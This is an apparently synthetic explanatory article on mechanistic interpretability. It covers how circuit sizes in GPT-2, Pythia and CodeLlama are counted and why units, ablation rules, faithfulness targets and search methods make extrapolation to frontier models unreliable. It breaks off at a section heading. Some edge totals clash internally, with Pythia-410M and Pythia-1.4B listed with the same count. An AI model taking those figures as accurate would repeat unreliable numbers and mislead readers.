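# Extrapolating measured explanation sizes to judge whether frontier models can be fully reverse-engineered

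## What the size of an explanation means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the process that trains a language model, but they don't write the procedures the model follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights, which the finished model uses to predict what comes next in a text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering those procedures to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

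Researchers have more or less reverse-engineered single behaviours in small models and counted the parts that each explanation needed. People now use those counts to argue about how many parts a complete explanation of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) would need, and whether such an explanation could show that the model is safe. The counts help answer these questions only if the reader knows what the researchers counted and how they tested each explanation.

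### Inside a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

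The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies some of the information there to the current position. The second half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It contains many neurons, each of which responds when the stream matches a pattern in its weights and then adds its own output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they had made much less progress on MLPs than on attention, and many later counts reflect this imbalance.

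Since every component adds to the stream and every later component reads the sum, any component can directly affect any later one, and each such link is called an edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) writes the input to a component as the initial vector plus one term for each earlier component's output. An edge is one term in that sum. The number of edges therefore grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model widely used in interpretability experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads in all, and about 117 million weights. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents it as a graph with several separate inputs for each head, which gives 32,923 edges.

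### One behaviour, worked out by hand

GPT-2 small tends to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Predicting this name is called the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a set of such sentences from 15 templates and found that the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. They then looked for the attention heads responsible.

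A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and writing down the one that is left. The heads do roughly this. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it directs a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The full account has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the heads make the right answer less likely. Eight "backup" heads take over the copying only when the three main name movers are disabled, so removing all three reduces the margin by just 5%.

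Those 26 heads are a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested it using ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with a neutral or altered value to see what depends on it. They replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with that head's average activity on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated. With only the circuit intact, the margin fell by 0.46 to 87% of its original value, a percentage called the circuit's faithfulness.

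The 26 heads give 87% of the behaviour but explain less of it than that figure suggests, for two reasons that Wang and colleagues report themselves. First, the circuit and the full model can behave differently after losing the same heads. A search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two margins differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original margin. Second, the circuit contains no MLPs, which kept running, unexplained, throughout the main tests. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first sent the margin to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The figure of 26 is the size of the part that Wang and colleagues explained, and it doesn't show how large an explanation of the rest would be.

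### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture that engineers designed, but the model's computation may not divide into the same parts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are properties of the input or context that the model represents, often as directions in its activation space. For example, "this name has occurred before" would be a feature of the IOI sentence.

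A model can hold more features than it has neurons by storing them along almost perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others. The interference is minor if most features are absent most of the time. In one experiment, a tiny network had to fit five features into two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when the features were always present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

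The usual tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as a small two-layer network with a very wide middle. The first layer translates the activations of the model under study into a long list of numbers called latents, and training forces nearly all of them to be zero at any moment. The second layer holds a dictionary with one direction per latent, and rebuilds the original activations from the few latents that are active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. But a latent may not match a feature that the model uses, and the size of the dictionary depends partly on the researcher, who picks the number of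 latents before training starts.

### Five things that fix the number

Explanation size is the number of parts an explanation needs to reach a stated level of faithfulness. Written out in full it depends on five things:

The size of an explanation, written *size*(*M*, *B*, *u*, *a*, *f*), is the smallest number of parts, counted in unit *u*, that preserve behaviour *B* of subject model *M* at faithfulness *f* or better when ablation rule *a* removes everything else.

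The IOI circuit shows how much each of them matters. The unit is the plainest case, because here the circuit itself stays the same and the number still moves:

| Unit | In the circuit | In GPT-2 small | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Heads at particular token positions | – | – | 1.1% |
| Edges, with MLP links added | 1,041 | 32,923 | 3.2% |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the third from Conmy and colleagues, who had to add the connections to the MLPs to make the circuit run as a graph. The retained share is circuit size divided by the model's total. The IOI circuit can correctly be described as about 1% of the model or as 18%, but extrapolating from these figures to a larger model would give very different results. Other papers use different units. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)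 counts neurons.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation rule, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, whether to substitute zeros, averages or activity from another sentence, and whether to do so at every token position. When they reran the IOI circuit under several combinations of these choices, the original combination gave a faithfulness score of 87%, while other reasonable ones gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

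This is worse than measurement noise, because the ablation rule partly determines what the circuit is supposed to do. Replacing a component's activity with zeros removes all the information it carried, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must also contain the components that supply that information. Replacing the activity with an average over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit doesn't need those components. Miller and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where they knew the correct answer. One edge that carried only token positions was part of the circuit under zero ablation, but not when they substituted activity from another input.

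The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that IOI circuits for a model trained in the standard way took 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000 to reach 95%. The choice of faithfulness measure matters too. Wang and colleagues used the share of the model's logit margin that the circuit keeps. Conmy and colleagues mostly used KL divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the circuit's and is zero when they agree. In their set-up, the hand-made IOI circuit kept a margin of 3.24 out of 4.11, or 79%, with a divergence of 0.44. There is no general way to convert one measure into the other.

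Anyone reporting an explanation's size should name the subject model, even when its size and architecture seem enough to identify it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports that at the 95% threshold, the standard model needed 16,000 edges and its adversarially trained counterpart needed 2,000.

The behaviour is the hardest of the five to define. "IOI" names a family of tasks, and Miller and colleagues found the circuit more faithful on sentences that name the giver first than on those that name the receiver first. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, which is already low, and −0.62 on sentences with three. Even whether GPT-2 small can do the task depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% counts only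 how often the model ranks the correct name above the other one, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%.

Researchers report the smallest circuit that their search found, which may not be the smallest that exists, because checking every possible subset of 32,923 edges is infeasible. Bhaskar and colleagues, using a better search, found IOI circuits that were as faithful as those of the next-best method and had 2.65 times fewer edges. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a toy example of a three-part circuit that fails if any one part is removed but works if a particular two are removed together. A method that removes one part at a time would stop at three parts, when one would be enough. Published sizes are therefore upper bounds on the smallest possible size, and a trend in them can reflect better search methods as easily as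 anything about the models.

An explanation size cannot be extrapolated if any of the five is missing. Suppose one study reports 26 heads in a small model at 87% and another reports thousands of edges in a larger one at a given KL divergence. The slope of a line through those two points mixes the change in model size with changes of unit, rule and target, so it cannot be used to predict the explanation size for a third model.

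### Three quantities that people run together

Circuit size measures how many parts of a model are needed for one behaviour, such as GPT-2 small finishing a particular kind of sentence with "Mary". It doesn't measure how many are needed for everything else the model can do.

Dictionary size is the size of an explanation of the activations at one place in the model, across all the text on which the SAE was trained. A dictionary covers far more text than a circuit does, but explains less about how the model processes it. A dictionary might well contain a latent for repeated names, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs break up the activations passing between the model's mechanisms without describing the mechanisms themselves. The latent would therefore not explain how the model gets from the repeated name to "Mary".

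The third quantity is a score, not a count of parts. Researchers build a replacement model, in which an interpretable reconstruction stands in for some of the internals, run it on ordinary text, and measure how much worse it predicts than the original model does. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case from GPT-4 in which an enormous dictionary still produced a poor replacement. With the dictionary's 16 million latents inserted, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

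None of the three determines either of the others. Multiplying a circuit's size by the number of behaviours does not give the size of a dictionary, because circuits may share parts. A high replacement score does not imply a short explanation either, because any model is a perfectly faithful replacement for itself, yet replacing it with itself explains nothing.

### What the projections are for

Fully reverse-engineering a model means explaining all of its computation in a form that people or their tools can check and use. Sharkey and colleagues split the work into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. A list of edges completes the first step for one behaviour. Researchers have fully reverse-engineered some very small models, such as a transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic)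 using Fourier transforms. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues judged this intractable for language models, which is why the field works on single tasks.

Enumerative safety means certifying a model by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. The superposition paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues motivates this by arguing that a complete list would allow claims of the form "no part of this model does such-and-such", which no amount of testing on examples can support. Because the list must be complete, the approach depends more on dictionary size and replacement quality than on the size of any circuit.

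Nearly all detailed circuit counts come from small models because larger ones took too much compute and human work to analyze. Conmy and colleagues' automated search tests edges one at a time. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, while CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion weights, has 3.88 million, and each test on it takes more compute. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a faster method on CodeLlama-13B, but such a method returns a list of edges, and someone still has to work out what they do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes the field's methods as largely limited to small or simplified models.

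Projection from small models is thus a substitute for measurements that hardly anyone has made. It rests on the hope, stated in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), that circuits in smaller models can be informative about larger ones. In the earlier IOI work, Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, with mixed results. They again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output. But some of those heads did not attend to either name, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the larger model was doing something more complicated.

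## How circuit size changes as models grow

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-2 medium but did not produce a second count to compare with their 26 heads. To learn whether and how fast circuits grow with the model, researchers need counts for the same behaviour in several models that differ in little except size. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. Each model's name gives its approximate number of weights, so Pythia-410M has about 410 million.

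### Four tasks in one family of models

The earliest of these comparisons, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, covers circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One is IOI. In the greater-than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. In subject-verb agreement, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The fourth task measures whether the model favours "he" over "she" when continuing a sentence about Paul.

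Conmy and colleagues' search would have been too slow for the larger models, so the researchers used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much the model's performance would drop if an edge carried activity from an altered sentence, such as one with the two names swapped. It scores every edge in the same number of passes, whatever the model's size. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and counted the nodes (attention heads and MLPs) in that circuit.

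Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The linear correlation between model size and node count was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

These correlations give the direction of the trend but not its slope, so they aren't enough on their own to project a circuit size for a frontier model. A correlation of 0.9 could come from circuits whose node count grows by 10% when the model grows tenfold, or from circuits whose node count also grows tenfold.

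The node counts behind them are also averages over training. EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each model as it trained, called checkpoints, and the researchers averaged over all of them. These include early checkpoints at which the model could not yet do the task, when, as the researchers acknowledge, a circuit for it generally means little. After a model had learned the task, its circuit size sometimes stayed steady and sometimes varied widely, with no clear pattern by model or task.

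The researchers' findings about what the extra nodes do are more informative. They worked out the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M by hand and found roughly the procedure that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. In models with up to 2.8 billion weights, heads of the expected kind generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the last step. The circuits differed slightly between models. For instance, the larger models' circuits had heads that specialise in spotting duplicate tokens, while Pythia-160M's did not.

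The larger circuits had more heads doing the same jobs, and the procedure stayed much the same. This is fairly good news for reverse-engineering, since a description of the procedure need not get longer when forty heads carry it out instead of ten. But the list of parts gets longer, and someone has to check that each extra head does what it appears to do. At some steps, the heads of known types also left a good part of the effect unexplained.

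### Why the share falls while the count rises

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, counted edges in five Pythia models and found a trend that seems to go the other way. In their main task, which is copying, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They built prompts from five sets of words (rare, common, two frequency bands in between, and a mixture) and drew three fresh samples for each set, which gave 15 circuits per model.

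ACDC, the search method by Conmy and colleagues, tests a model's edges one at a time. It replaces the activity on an edge with activity from a prompt in which the repeated words are different, and discards the edge if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. On average, the search kept 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70M and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. Taken alone, these percentages suggest that a larger model needs a smaller circuit to copy a word.

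These shares are fractions of different totals, though, because Pythia-70M has 1,324 edges in this representation and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581. The smaller model's circuit has 0.309 × 1,324 ≈ 409 edges, and the larger model's has 0.028 × 80,581 ≈ 2,260 (the exact average is 2,277). The circuit therefore grew 5.6-fold even though its share of the model's edges fell elevenfold.

| Model | Edges in the model | Retained share, copying | Copying circuit (edges) | Copying circuit at one common threshold | Agreement circuit (edges) |
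|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 | 590 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,407 | 1,396 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,581 | 2,073 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 915 | 1,425 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,277 | 2,097 | 386 |

A circuit can gain edges while making up a smaller share of the model, because the total number of possible edges grows faster. If circuit size is proportional to *E*^α, where *E* is the number of edges in the whole model, then the retained share is proportional to *E*^(α−1). For any α between 0 and 1, the count rises and the share falls as the model grows. The averages for Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B give α ≈ 0.42. Two points are not enough to establish a power law, but they show that a falling share is not evidence that the circuit is shrinking.

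The projected circuit size depends heavily on whether the circuit's number of edges or its share of the model's edges is assumed to stay constant. In a model with 3.88 million edges, a constant share of 2.8% would mean a circuit of about 109,000 edges, while a constant count would mean 2,277.

Pythia-1B breaks both trends. Its circuit contains 9.1% of the model's edges, about twice the share for the smaller Pythia-410M, but has only a quarter as many edges as Pythia-410M's circuit. Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, while Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8, so the larger model puts its weights into fewer, wider components and has about an eighth as many edges in total. A plot of circuit size against number of weights will therefore dip at one billion, and the dip has a lot to do with how EleutherAI laid out the model.

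### How much of the growth comes from the researchers' choices

The threshold varied across the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds on each model, filtered the results by accuracy, divergence from the full model, and an expected range of circuit sizes for that model, and then picked one by hand. The expected range is a problem for using the counts as a growth curve, because it lets a prior guess about circuit size influence the measurement. The circuits' average KL divergence from the full model also rises from 0.25 in Pythia-70M to 0.56 in Pythia-1.4B, so the larger model's circuit matches the full model's output less closely.

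Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a robustness check at neighbouring thresholds, one of which, about 0.00063, is common to all five models. The fifth column of the table gives the edge counts at that threshold. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, which have similar total numbers of edges, have circuits of 1,396 and 1,425 edges there. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same total number, have circuits of 2,073 and 2,097.

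This close match suggests that the copying circuit grows with the number of layers and heads, and that widening the components adds almost nothing. Growth is also slower on these figures, at 3.6-fold from the smallest model to the largest (α ≈ 0.31). Extending the two power laws to a model with a thousand times as many edges gives a circuit about 18 times as large with α = 0.42 and about 8 times as large with α = 0.31.

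The evidence for this pattern is thin, however. Each of these counts comes from a single circuit, and a common threshold doesn't guarantee equal faithfulness. At this same threshold the divergence was 0.28 for Pythia-160M and 0.50 for Pythia-1.4B. (How far the standard of faithfulness can move a count is the subject of the next section.)

The pattern also fails on the second task that Bayat Makou and colleagues tried, subject-verb agreement with a distracting noun in between. For example, "The curtains near the scaffold" should be followed by "are". The circuits were much smaller than on the first task and grew with each larger model, from 30 edges to 386. The three middle models had the same threshold, and Pythia-410M needed 133 edges while Pythia-1B needed 151, although Pythia-1B has only an eighth as many edges in total. The 13-fold rise is probably exaggerated, since the smallest model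 had the loosest threshold and the largest had the strictest.

Circuit size depends about as much on the behaviour as on the model. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B each had the same threshold on both tasks, and in both models copying took about six times as many edges as agreement. The copying circuits in Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B differ in size by roughly the same factor.

Measured circuit size also depends on the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the copying experiment with EAP-IG, the gradient method from the four-task comparison. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC circuits recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy. To recover half, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in Pythia-70M, twice as many in Pythia-160M, three times in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and five times in Pythia-1.4B.

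Those multiples imply circuits of roughly 600 edges in the smallest model and 11,400 in the largest. That is about 19-fold growth by one method, compared with 5.6-fold by the other over the same range. The 19 is approximate because the multiples come from a coarse grid of sizes, but the gap between the methods clearly widens as the models grow. Some of the growth in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* may have the same cause, but its tasks and measure of performance are different, so the multiples can't be applied to it directly.

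### A stable count of unstable parts

For a given model, kind of word and threshold, the size of the copying circuit is fairly reproducible. In Pythia-1.4B it varied by a few percent between samples, but only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three samples, compared with 68% to 73% in Pythia-70M. Each circuit still worked just as well on the prompts from the other samples.

Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If a model has several routes that can each perform the task, a search that deletes edges one at a time has to keep one of them, and small differences in the prompts can change which one it keeps. The edges shared by all five kinds of prompt recovered, on their own, 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges that appeared for at least three of the five kinds recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in the four larger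 models.

Dutta and colleagues, as cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found similar redundancy in a larger model, Llama-2 7B. During step-by-step reasoning, several parallel pathways write the same answer, each drawing on a different part of the text.

The 2,277 edges in Pythia-1.4B are enough to do the copying, but the model contains other edges that could have replaced many of them. An account of everything in the model that can copy a word would therefore be longer, and the overlap figures suggest that the difference grows with scale. A single circuit may be enough to explain how a model can perform a task, but anyone who wants to be sure that the model cannot perform it would also have to find the alternatives.

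### Induction heads

Circuit size follows a flatter trend when it is measured by counting heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads, a central part of how transformers copy repeated text. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Xu tested models on sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end, so that the model should predict B. A head counted as part of the circuit if its attention to B was at least 50 times what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu then zeroed all the selected heads together and compared the damage with that from removing randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

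The induction circuit had 3 to 6 of 144 attention heads, depending on the threshold, in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights. It had 11 of 384 heads in Pythia-410M, 3 of 128 in Pythia-1B, and 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B, a model from a different family. It had 4 of 256 in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. Xu concludes that 3 to 11 heads carry induction across this range, and that the circuit grows more slowly than the number of heads.

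The drop from 11 heads in Pythia-410M to 3 in Pythia-1B resembles the drop in edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between the same two models, but the drop in heads depends heavily on the cut-off. In Pythia-1B, the three heads above the 50-fold cut-off account for 94% of the effect. Lowering the cut-off to 30-fold gives six heads and 99% of the effect, and it takes 11 heads, at 10-fold, to bring the model's accuracy to zero. Pythia-410M's accuracy also reaches zero at 11 heads, so the two circuits are the same size by that stricter standard.

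Xu's counts are also so small partly because they measure something narrower. If removing three heads eliminates the behaviour, the model needs at least some of them, but those heads may not be able to do the task without the rest of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for that ability by keeping only the circuit. Xu found that induction in Pythia-1B also collapses after the removal of eight other heads, which attend to the previous token and supply information that induction heads use. A fuller account would therefore include at least 11 heads, not counting MLPs.

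Most of the models also nearly always fail the synthetic test, which further weakens it. With all their heads in place, the three models in the one-billion class got between 1% and 5% of the 2,000 sequences right. Pythia-1B copies almost perfectly when five words repeat, as in the prompts of Bayat Makou and colleagues, so Xu measured only a weak form of the model's copying ability. Removing one random set of heads from Pythia-1B raised its accuracy from 4% to 36%, although removing each of eight other random sets gave an average of only 8%. Evidence from ordinary text supports the OLMoE circuit, at least. Removing its four heads reduced accuracy on predictions that repeat an earlier token 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

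Xu also reports the share of heads that have any recognisable job, such as attending to the previous token or to the start of the text. This share was 19.4% in the 124-million-weight model, 18.8% in Pythia-160M and 16.9% in Pythia-410M. If it held in larger models, the number of specialised heads would grow in proportion to the total number of heads, even while each circuit stayed small.

The fraction partly reflects how many heads Xu chose to classify. Xu classified only the top 30 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 in Pythia-410M, ranked by how varied their output was over training. Both cut-offs are 20.8% of the model's heads, so the fraction could not exceed 20.8%, and it would be nearly constant whenever most of the top-ranked heads had a recognisable function. A separate method, which counts heads whose attention to the induction target exceeds a noise level, gave about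 18% for both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. But in the larger models its results ranged from 4.7% in OLMo 1B to 27.3% in OLMoE, so Xu limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale.

### Attempts above ten billion weights

As early as 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues used circuit analysis to study how a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion weights), answers multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*).

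The main case for edge counts is CodeLlama-13B, which Bhaskar and colleagues analyzed with a method called Edge Pruning. The method gives each edge an adjustable dial between its normal activity and its activity on an altered prompt. Training turns as many dials as possible toward the altered activity while keeping the output close to the original model's. Each dial is finally set fully to one side or the other, and the edges that still carry normal activity form the circuit. Edge Pruning adjusts all the dials at once, so it doesn't have to test edges one by one as ACDC does, but it needs extra memory to keep the contributions of earlier components separate.

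The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions, which are formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that explain the task in words and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its 3.88 million edges, or fewer than about 1,550. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its edges with the larger one, and each worked well on the other's prompts.

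The hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,041 edges, close to the size of the Boolean logic circuit in CodeLlama-13B, even though CodeLlama-13B has 118 times as many edges in total, counted by the same convention. This near-match is weak evidence that a circuit needs about a thousand edges whatever the size of the model, because the two circuits carry out different behaviours and come from different search methods with different standards of success. Even within a single Pythia model, the circuits for copying and agreement differ six-fold in size.

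The CodeLlama result shows that a model with 13 billion weights can carry out at least one non-trivial task to its normal standard using a very small part of its graph. It therefore cannot be a general rule that circuits contain a fixed few percent of a model's edges. The result doesn't provide a growth rate, which would require a circuit for the same task, found in the same way, in a smaller model.

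### Tasks that small models can already do

Such a comparison is hard to arrange because the smaller model has to be able to do the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* uses four tasks chosen partly for that reason. All its models except the weakest, Pythia-70M, ended training with about the same performance, whatever their size. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, every model from Pythia-160M upwards was right at least 92.9% of the time.

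Even on these tasks, circuit sizes for the smallest models are unreliable. Pythia-70M never learned IOI, and its accuracy on copying ranged from 30% for rare words to 67% for the most common. A circuit that preserves most of a poor performance may be small because there is little to preserve, in which case a growth curve that starts from it will be too steep.

The choice of tasks matters more for the largest models, because the measured trends show how the circuit for a skill that smaller models already have changes when a model has more room than the skill requires. One way to use the spare room is to spread the work over more heads, as the Pythia models seem to do with IOI. A skill that appears only in larger models might instead need more steps, or a different procedure in each model. The four-task comparison stopped at 2.8 billion weights because finding circuits in the two largest Pythia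 models would have taken too much computing power, and its researchers think it very possible that tasks too hard for small models would show different trends.

Bhaskar and colleagues chose CodeLlama-13B because they wanted to study behaviours that emerge only in large models. GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M have no circuit for such a behaviour, so a curve of its circuit size against model size can begin only at the size where the behaviour first appears. Researchers would then have to find circuits in several models above that size, where each search takes the most compute.

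## How the standard of faithfulness changes the count

Each circuit size in the Pythia comparisons depends on the standard of faithfulness used, and the standard was not the same for every model. A looser standard gives a smaller circuit, but the factor by which the circuit shrinks differs from model to model, sometimes by enough to change which model has the larger circuit. Changing the standard can therefore change the growth rate used in a projection, which would stay the same if every circuit shrank by the same factor.

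### Two size curves that cross

The clearest example comes from two models of the same size. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Adam Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens of text. He trained one, the standard model, only to predict the next token. He trained the other, the robust model, to also predict it after an attack had nudged the input tokens' vectors in whatever direction hurt the prediction most. Both models still got more than 99% of IOI sentences right.

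Elimadi ranked each model's 32,491 edges with EAP-IG and measured how well the top *k* edges did the task. If *Y* is the logit margin between the right name and the wrong one, the faithfulness of those edges is

*F*(*k*) = (*Y*_circuit − *Y*_corrupt) / (*Y*_clean − *Y*_corrupt)

Here *Y*_clean is the intact model's margin, and *Y*_corrupt is the margin when every edge carries activity from a sentence with the names swapped. The circuit's size is the smallest *k* on a fixed grid at which *F* reaches the target.

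| Faithfulness target | Standard model (edges) | Robust model (edges) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training seems to double the size of the circuit if a researcher measures only at 70% faithfulness, to make no difference at 85%, and to cut the size to an eighth at 95%.

The curves cross because the standard model's curve has a long flat stretch. Its top 1,000 edges reach 87%, 2,000 reach 89%, 4,000 reach 90%, 8,000 reach 91% and 16,000 reach 98%. The robust model's top 1,000 edges reach 91%. At that size the two circuits are only four percentage points apart, but a 90% target falls between them, and the standard model needs thousands more edges to reach it. Wherever a curve is this flat, a small change in the target causes a large change in the count.

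The eightfold gap at 95% could be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold, because Elimadi's grid doubles at each step above 1,000 edges. A count of 16,000 means between 8,000 and 16,000, and a count of 2,000 means between 1,000 and 2,000. The robust model reaches 97% at 2,000 edges, falls to 92% at 4,000 and recovers to 98% at 8,000. If a circuit had to reach 95% and stay at or above it as more edges were added, the robust model's count would be 8,000 and the gap would be twofold.

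The robust model's advantage at high targets replicated. Three other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90%, and 2,000 at 95%. In a second pair, trained on different text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The standard model's lead at 70% did not replicate, since the robust model in the second pair needed fewer edges there too. Each count comes from a single search on 200 prompts.

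These models all have the same number of weights, so they provide no direct evidence about scale, but the curves of a small and a large model could differ in the same way. In the four-task comparison in Pythia, circuits had to keep 80% of the model's performance, and Elimadi's first two models are tied at that level. If larger models' curves have longer flat stretches, circuits could grow slowly with model size at 80% and much faster at 95%.

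### Which edges stay on during the test

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two levels of evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, only the circuit's edges carry their normal activity. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search removed. They say most circuit studies use this more lenient approach, testing whole components or sources.

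A source-level test is more lenient for larger models. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP. A head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and one to the output. If the circuit contains just one of these edges, the test leaves all 392 on. In Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers with 8 heads and an MLP each, the equivalent number is 46.

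Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges shared by the copying circuits for all five kinds of prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges got about 12% of prompts right at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. The complete circuits do much better at the edge level, so the 85-point difference doesn't apply to them. The smaller model also had less room to improve, because it gets only about half of the prompts right even with nothing removed. In both models, accuracy on the source-level test was roughly that of the full model.

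The standard of faithfulness changes the measured growth rate as well as the scores. The shared edges number roughly 300 in Pythia-70M and 620 in Pythia-1.4B. A researcher who used source-level accuracy would accept them as complete explanations of copying and report that the circuit had roughly doubled. But these edges are not enough when judged by edge-level accuracy, and the full circuits grow 5.6-fold.

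No standard correction converts one kind of score into the other. When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by cutting individual edges outside it instead of whole heads, its score went up. When they also specified token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name by more than the full model's did. This can happen when the extra cuts remove connections that work against the right answer.

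### Equal accuracy, rising divergence

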